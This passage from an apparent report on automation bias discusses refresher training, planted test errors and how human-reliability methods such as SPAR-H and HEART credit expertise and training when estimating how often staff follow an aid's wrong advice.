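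Several features of the experiment may have hidden a benefit. The problem-solving group solved only 42% of the training failures without help, and some pilots struggled with the autopilot even when it was working. Van Leeuwen suggests longer training and more failures without a warning. These changes would also make the experiment more relevant to omission errors, because a warning on the display makes a failure much easier to notice.

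Research on drivers adds little about transfer. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) notes that training can improve drivers' understanding of driver-assistance systems, but that little is known about what makes it effective. AAA's *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn’t Make Perfect* describes a study of 39 experienced drivers who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. The researchers assessed them at the start and several more times. Such follow-up is rare and useful, but a driver can understand a system's limits and still fail to watch for them.

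Another driving experiment found that training helped people take over more quickly and smoothly from a car that can drive itself only in some conditions. The researchers attributed this mainly to better practical skills, and less to changes in trust. Such a car normally signals the driver to take over, so these skills may not help when it makes a mistake without signaling.

### Refresher training

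The usual remedy for fading skills is to repeat the training. Airline pilots typically return to the simulator every six to twelve months, but there is no direct evidence that this is often enough to keep automation-bias errors down. The longest gap researchers appear to have tested is about a week.

Repetition can also make training easier without making people safer. Van Leeuwen points out that training organizations have a limited stock of scenarios, so refresher sessions become more predictable the longer a pilot has been employed. In one simulator study, 18 active Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies they had practiced in training. They responded well when the emergencies arose in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied more when the emergencies came unexpectedly. A pilot who passes a predictable check may still handle a real failure badly.

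People get some refreshers on the job. Van Leeuwen cites a survey in which Dutch airline pilots reported an average of about three automation surprises a year (times when the automation did something they did not expect). Each surprise could remind a pilot to keep checking. But pilots can report only the surprises they noticed, and these may involve different functions from the one that fails next.

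Refresher training should probably include failures at unexpected times, but not so many that people stop trusting a good aid. In an experiment with 300 simple color judgments, one group's aid improved from 50% to 100% correct, yet the group's trust in it still declined. Trainees who mostly see an aid fail may likewise be slow to recognize that it is usually right.

### Planting errors in everyday work

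An organization could instead make sure that people keep encountering automation failures at work. Airports already do something similar when they screen bags. Software occasionally adds a fake image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterward that it was a test. An employer could adapt this method to automation bias by planting cases in which the aid gives wrong advice or misses a problem.

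Planted errors would address the problem in the Laplace example, because people would no longer see thousands of correct outputs in a row. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the employer plants five more errors in every 1,000. Someone who handles 5,000 cases a year would see about 30 errors instead of 5, and would have a much better reason to keep checking.

Some indirect evidence suggests that planting errors could reduce automation bias. In the 2007 experiment by Singh and colleagues, people detected more of the automation's failures when its reliability varied than when it stayed high. But the automation failed far more often than most employers would tolerate, and the session lasted only an hour. Nobody appears to have shown that planted errors reduce automation bias over months of real work, or how many would be enough.

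Planted errors would also let an employer measure how often people miss an aid's mistakes, because the employer knows the right answers. Real omission errors are hard to count because a problem that both the aid and the operator miss may never be discovered. If 20 people each met 25 planted errors a year and missed 40% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between people.

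The tests would have to resemble the aid's real failures. In an airport-screening experiment, screeners missed more knives when an explosives-detection aid marked something elsewhere in the image than when it marked nothing. A test that added a knife to an unmarked image would not measure this effect. If planted items looked artificial, screeners might also learn to spot the tests without getting better at finding real weapons.

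Planting wrong advice is much riskier in medicine than in airport screening. Airport software can reveal that a bomb image was fake as soon as the screener decides, before anyone acts on the decision. A hospital could plant wrong advice about a scan if it corrected the report before the patient's doctor saw it. But a planted error in a drug dose could reach the patient within minutes, so a simulator would be a safer place to test whether a nurse would question the dose.

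## Crediting expertise and training in error-probability estimates

Few employers have measured how often their own staff miss an aid's mistakes, so safety analysts usually start from published figures. Some of these figures assume a large benefit from experience. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets an expert's probability of misdiagnosing a problem at one-twentieth of a newcomer's. Experiments with wrong advice have found smaller differences, with experts erring at best about a third as often as less expert people. Failure-exposure training has reduced errors by more than that, but its true benefit could be close to zero.

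### How the methods use multipliers

In SPAR-H, the base error probability is 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. Low experience multiplies the diagnosis figure by 10, so a new operator has a 0.1 chance of getting a diagnosis wrong. Under NRC guidance, the analyst then adjusts for any dependence on earlier errors.

HEART, a British method from 1985, treats each multiplier as a maximum. The analyst judges how much of the worst case applies:

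effect = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion that applies + 1

The maximum effect for an unfamiliar situation is 17. If a situation is 40% as unfamiliar as the worst case, the effect is (17 − 1) × 0.4 + 1, or 7.4.

The table also includes THERP, a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, and IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's newer method.

| Method | Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| THERP | Novice compared with skilled worker under the same stress | 1 to 2 |
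| HEART | Unfamiliar situation | Up to 17 |
| HEART | Inexperienced operator | Up to 3 |
| SPAR-H | Low experience or training | 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action |
| SPAR-H | High experience or training | 0.5 |
| IDHEAS-ECA | Specific shortcomings in training or experience | 1 or more, depending on the shortcoming and the task |

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* gives separate weights to shortcomings such as infrequent training, instead of using a single multiplier for experience. The weights can differ between detecting a problem, understanding it and deciding what to do. Good training does not lower the estimate below the base error probability, because the base already assumes good training. According to Hunter, Pan and colleagues, the NRC has begun to use the method and is exploring a move from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA.

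### The evidence behind the multipliers

*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces SPAR-H's values largely to THERP and expert judgment. Its account shows that the multiplier of 10 for low experience has a weak basis. The 1995 version of the method took it from THERP's multiplier for a novice under heavy stress. But THERP's multiplier for a skilled worker under the same stress is 5, so THERP attributes only a factor of 2 to inexperience. The rest is the effect of stress, which SPAR-H now counts separately.

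The credit of 0.5 for high experience has a similar problem. In the 1995 version, it was based on THERP's estimate that skilled workers make half as many errors as novices, and the base probability applied to well-trained people with little experience. In the current version, the base probability applies to people with more than six months of experience or training, and the credit goes to "a demonstrated master". The current version therefore applies an estimated difference between novices and skilled workers to the difference between ordinary qualified staff and experts.

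Even SPAR-H's developers have published different values for this credit. *Human Error Quantification Using Performance Shaping Factors in the SPAR-H Method* (Blackman, Gertman and Boring, 2008) gives it as 0.1. This may be a misprint, but an analyst who used it would estimate a fifth as many errors. Boring and Blackman also warn that the method "does not guarantee valid HEP [human error probability] estimates".

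Bell and Williams (2016) checked HEART more recently in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. They assessed about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data, at least 10 participants per condition and a sample representative of working people. They left 32 of the method's 38 conditions unchanged, including the two for unfamiliarity and inexperience. But they kept a multiplier either because new evidence supported it or because they found nothing to challenge it, so an unchanged multiplier has not necessarily been confirmed.

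IDHEAS-ECA is based on the broadest evidence. Its base probabilities and weights come from an NRC database that draws on operating experience and studies from inside and outside the nuclear industry.

None of the experience and training values in these methods came from studies of people working with AI advisers. THERP and HEART date from the 1980s, and much of the evidence behind SPAR-H comes from THERP. An analyst who applies these methods' multipliers to a doctor using diagnostic AI assumes that experience helps people catch an aid's errors as much as it helps them avoid their own.

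### What the experiments found

The table gives the main results described earlier as risk ratios, so they can be compared with the multipliers. The intervals are approximate, and some are too narrow because they were calculated as if repeated decisions by the same person were independent.

| Comparison | People tested | Error type | Delay before testing | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
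| **Expertise** | | | | |
| Very experienced and beginner mammogram readers (Dratsch and colleagues) | 16 radiologists | Commission | Not applicable | 0.68 (0.56–0.83) |
| Radiologists and other physicians (Gaube and colleagues) | 265 physicians | Commission | Not applicable | 0.80 (0.68–0.94) |
| Knee specialists and general orthopedists (Wang and colleagues) | 24 clinicians | Commission, reversals only | Not applicable | 0.36 |
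| Expert and non-expert endoscopists (Roser and colleagues) | 22 endoscopists | Commission, reversals only | Not applicable | 0.96 (0.4–2.3) |
| **Instruction** | | | | |
| Lesson on automation bias (Skitka) | Undergraduates | Commission | Same session | 0.67 (0.51–0.89) |
| Lesson on ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | 36 high school students | Commission | Soon after the lesson | 0.87 (0.6–1.3) |
| **Failure exposure** | | | | |
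| Practice with missed faults (Bahner and colleagues) | 21 engineering students | Omission, first miss | Same day | 0.23 (0.06–0.83) |
| One early wrong diagnosis (Manzey and colleagues) | 88 engineering students | Commission | Same session | 0.22 (0.05–0.97) |

SPAR-H implies a much larger benefit of expertise than these studies found. Its multipliers for diagnosis are 10 for low expertise and 0.5 for high expertise, a 20-fold difference. The mammography experiment compared similar extremes of experience, but its beginners made only about 1.5 times as many errors as its experts. This is partly because the beginners erred 80% of the time, so their error rate could not be much higher. But the odds of an error, which have no such ceiling, still differed by a factor of only about 3.4. THERP's factor of 2 is closer to the evidence.

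The ratios for failure exposure look much better than those for instruction, but they come from students tested within hours. The ratio of 0.23 for missed faults also applies only to the first miss, and it rose to about 0.8 at the second. An analyst estimating errors over a year with many failures should not apply 0.23 to every failure.

### When the base probability is high

SPAR-H's base error probabilities are far too low for cases when an aid is wrong. Its base probability of a diagnosis error is 0.01, and the multiplier for low experience raises this only to 0.1. In the experiments by Manzey, Bahner and their colleagues, about 20% to 75% of students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis when they had not seen it give one before.

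SPAR-H has a multiplier of 50 for missing or misleading instruments, which would raise the base error probability to 0.5. This is closer to the measured rates, but the multiplier is a poor match for commission errors. It covers cases in which the information people need is not available from any source, whereas a commission error requires that other information contradict the aid.

Once the base is realistic, simple multiplication can give impossible answers. If people follow 80% of an aid's wrong recommendations and the multiplier for inexperience is 3, the result is 0.8 × 3, or a probability of 2.4. SPAR-H has a formula that prevents this:

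adjusted probability = (base × multiplier) / [base × (multiplier − 1) + 1]

With a base of 0.8 and a multiplier of 3, the formula gives 2.4/2.6, or about 0.92. It multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and tripling them gives 12 to 1, or a probability of 12/13. The SPAR-H worksheets call for the formula when three or more conditions make performance worse, but with a base this high, simple multiplication can push the probability above 1 with only one such condition.

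The choice of scale also matters for credits below 1. Multiplying a probability of 0.8 by 0.5 gives 0.4, but multiplying the corresponding odds by 0.5 gives a probability of 0.67. The two scales nearly agree for rare errors, so analysts used to those errors may never have had to ask which scale they were using. For automation bias, they should apply a risk ratio to the probability and an odds ratio to the odds.

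The SPAR-H formula keeps the estimated error probability below 1, but the estimate may still be inaccurate because the odds ratio may differ between easy and hard cases. It is safest to use a ratio only where the base probability is close to that in the study that produced the ratio.

### A worked estimate

Suppose an aid gives a wrong diagnosis in 2% of cases, and its users behave like the 88 students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Of the students who had not seen the aid fail that day, 20.5% followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The chance that the aid is wrong and the user follows it is then 0.0041 per case (0.02 × 0.205) for users who have not seen it fail that day and 0.0009 (0.02 × 0.045) for those who have.

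The last row of the table uses a risk ratio of 0.97, the upper end of the 95% interval, instead of the experiment's estimate of 0.22.

| Assumption | Wrong diagnoses followed | Probability per case | Errors in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure exposure | 20.5% | 0.0041 | 409 |
| Failure exposure, measured effect | 4.5% | 0.0009 | 91 |
| Failure exposure, upper end of interval | 19.8% | 0.0040 | 397 |

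The measured effect would prevent 318 errors, but an effect at the upper end of the interval would prevent only 12. The true benefit is probably well above 12, since 0.22 is the experiment's best estimate. But a safety case that must hold even if the training works poorly can include almost none of this benefit.

The starting figure is uncertain too. In another experiment in the same article, Manzey and colleagues found that 43% of students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. At that rate, the estimate without failure exposure would be 857 errors instead of 409.

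An employer can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring its own staff, for example by planting wrong recommendations and counting how often staff follow them. If trained staff follow 15% of them, the analyst should use that figure without a multiplier for expertise or training, because the measured rate already reflects both.

### What an analyst may credit

Omission and commission errors need separate multipliers. Suppose an aid's first failure is equally likely to be a missed fault or a wrong diagnosis. At the error rates in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, untrained students would err about 77% of the time. Practice with missed faults lowered omission errors to 18% but left commission errors at about 74%, so the average error rate would fall to 46%. An analyst who applied the omission ratio of 0.23 to both kinds of error would expect only 18%.

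Until better evidence appears, the multiplier for both instruction and expertise should be 1 for omission errors, in which people miss problems that an aid fails to flag. Skitka found no detectable effect of instruction on these errors. The studies of expertise in the table above tested only wrong advice, so they give no basis for crediting experts with fewer omission errors.

Analysts should also not multiply credits for expertise and training as if they were independent. Experienced staff may already have learned from real failures what the training teaches. If so, the training adds nothing, and the correct figure is 0.68 for expertise alone, rather than the 0.15 that results from multiplying it by 0.22 for failure exposure. Airline crews gained no detectable benefit from a lesson on automation bias, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

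Until a study tests trained and untrained people at each level of expertise, an analyst should credit either expertise or training, not both. The published methods offer some support for this caution. SPAR-H treats experience and training as a single factor, so its users cannot credit them separately. Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the effects of different factors may overlap and may not multiply. IDHEAS-ECA adds the effects of most conditions instead of multiplying them. Weights of 3 and 2 therefore raise the base probability by a factor of 4 (1 + (3 − 1) + (2 − 1)) rather than 6. The NRC has had the basis for this rule reviewed through a literature search and interviews with developers of such methods.

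Seniority alone should earn no credit, since there is no good evidence that extra years protect people who are already skilled. HEART also includes a penalty for age, which tends to rise with seniority. Bell and Williams recommend multiplying the error probability by 1.16 for every 10 years of age in tasks that involve detecting, recalling or recognizing things. Someone 30 years older would then be about 1.5 times as likely to err, which would cancel much of a modest credit for experience. A better basis for credit is a test of how well people do the task without the aid, using cases like those the aid gets wrong.

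Credit for training should last only as long as the organization has shown that the benefit does. Analysts using SPAR-H are supposed to consider how long ago people were trained, but its multipliers include no rate at which the benefit fades. They cannot estimate that rate from the experiments, because the longest delay before a test of automation-bias errors was about a week. Limiting credit to a week would rule out almost any credit in practice, because few organizations could retrain staff that often. It is more workable for organizations to test their own staff. If staff still catch more planted errors than untrained colleagues six months after a course, six months of credit is reasonable. After that, the multiplier should return to 1 unless the staff are tested again.

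### Regulation and the case for design changes

Regulators expect training but generally do not treat it as a substitute for safe design. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness does not eliminate errors, since students in Skitka's study still followed many wrong directives after learning about the bias.

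The Act requires providers first to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control those that remain, and to provide information and, where appropriate, training. The EU's medical device rules follow a similar order. US and EU certification rules for large airplanes assume that pilots are trained in the cockpit equipment, but they also require the equipment, as far as practicable, to help crews manage the errors they can be expected to make. None of these rules specifies how much an analyst may lower an error probability because staff are trained.

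The main argument for putting design first is that a better aid helps every user, regardless of what they remember. In the worked example, cutting the aid's error rate from 2% to 1% would prevent about 205 of the 409 errors if users checked as carefully as before. They might check less because the aid was more reliable, but the benefit would disappear only if they followed twice as large a share of its wrong diagnoses.

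Changing how an aid presents its advice is less certain to help. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response than when it only showed where the ice was. This suggests that an aid should sometimes leave the choice of action to the user.

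But Manzey and colleagues' comparison did not show the same benefit. The share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis was 43% with an aid that only diagnosed faults, 50% with one that also recommended actions, and 36% with one that also carried out the repair. With 14 students in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment, also a design change, had no detectable effect. An analyst should therefore ask for the same evidence before crediting a new interface as before crediting a training course.
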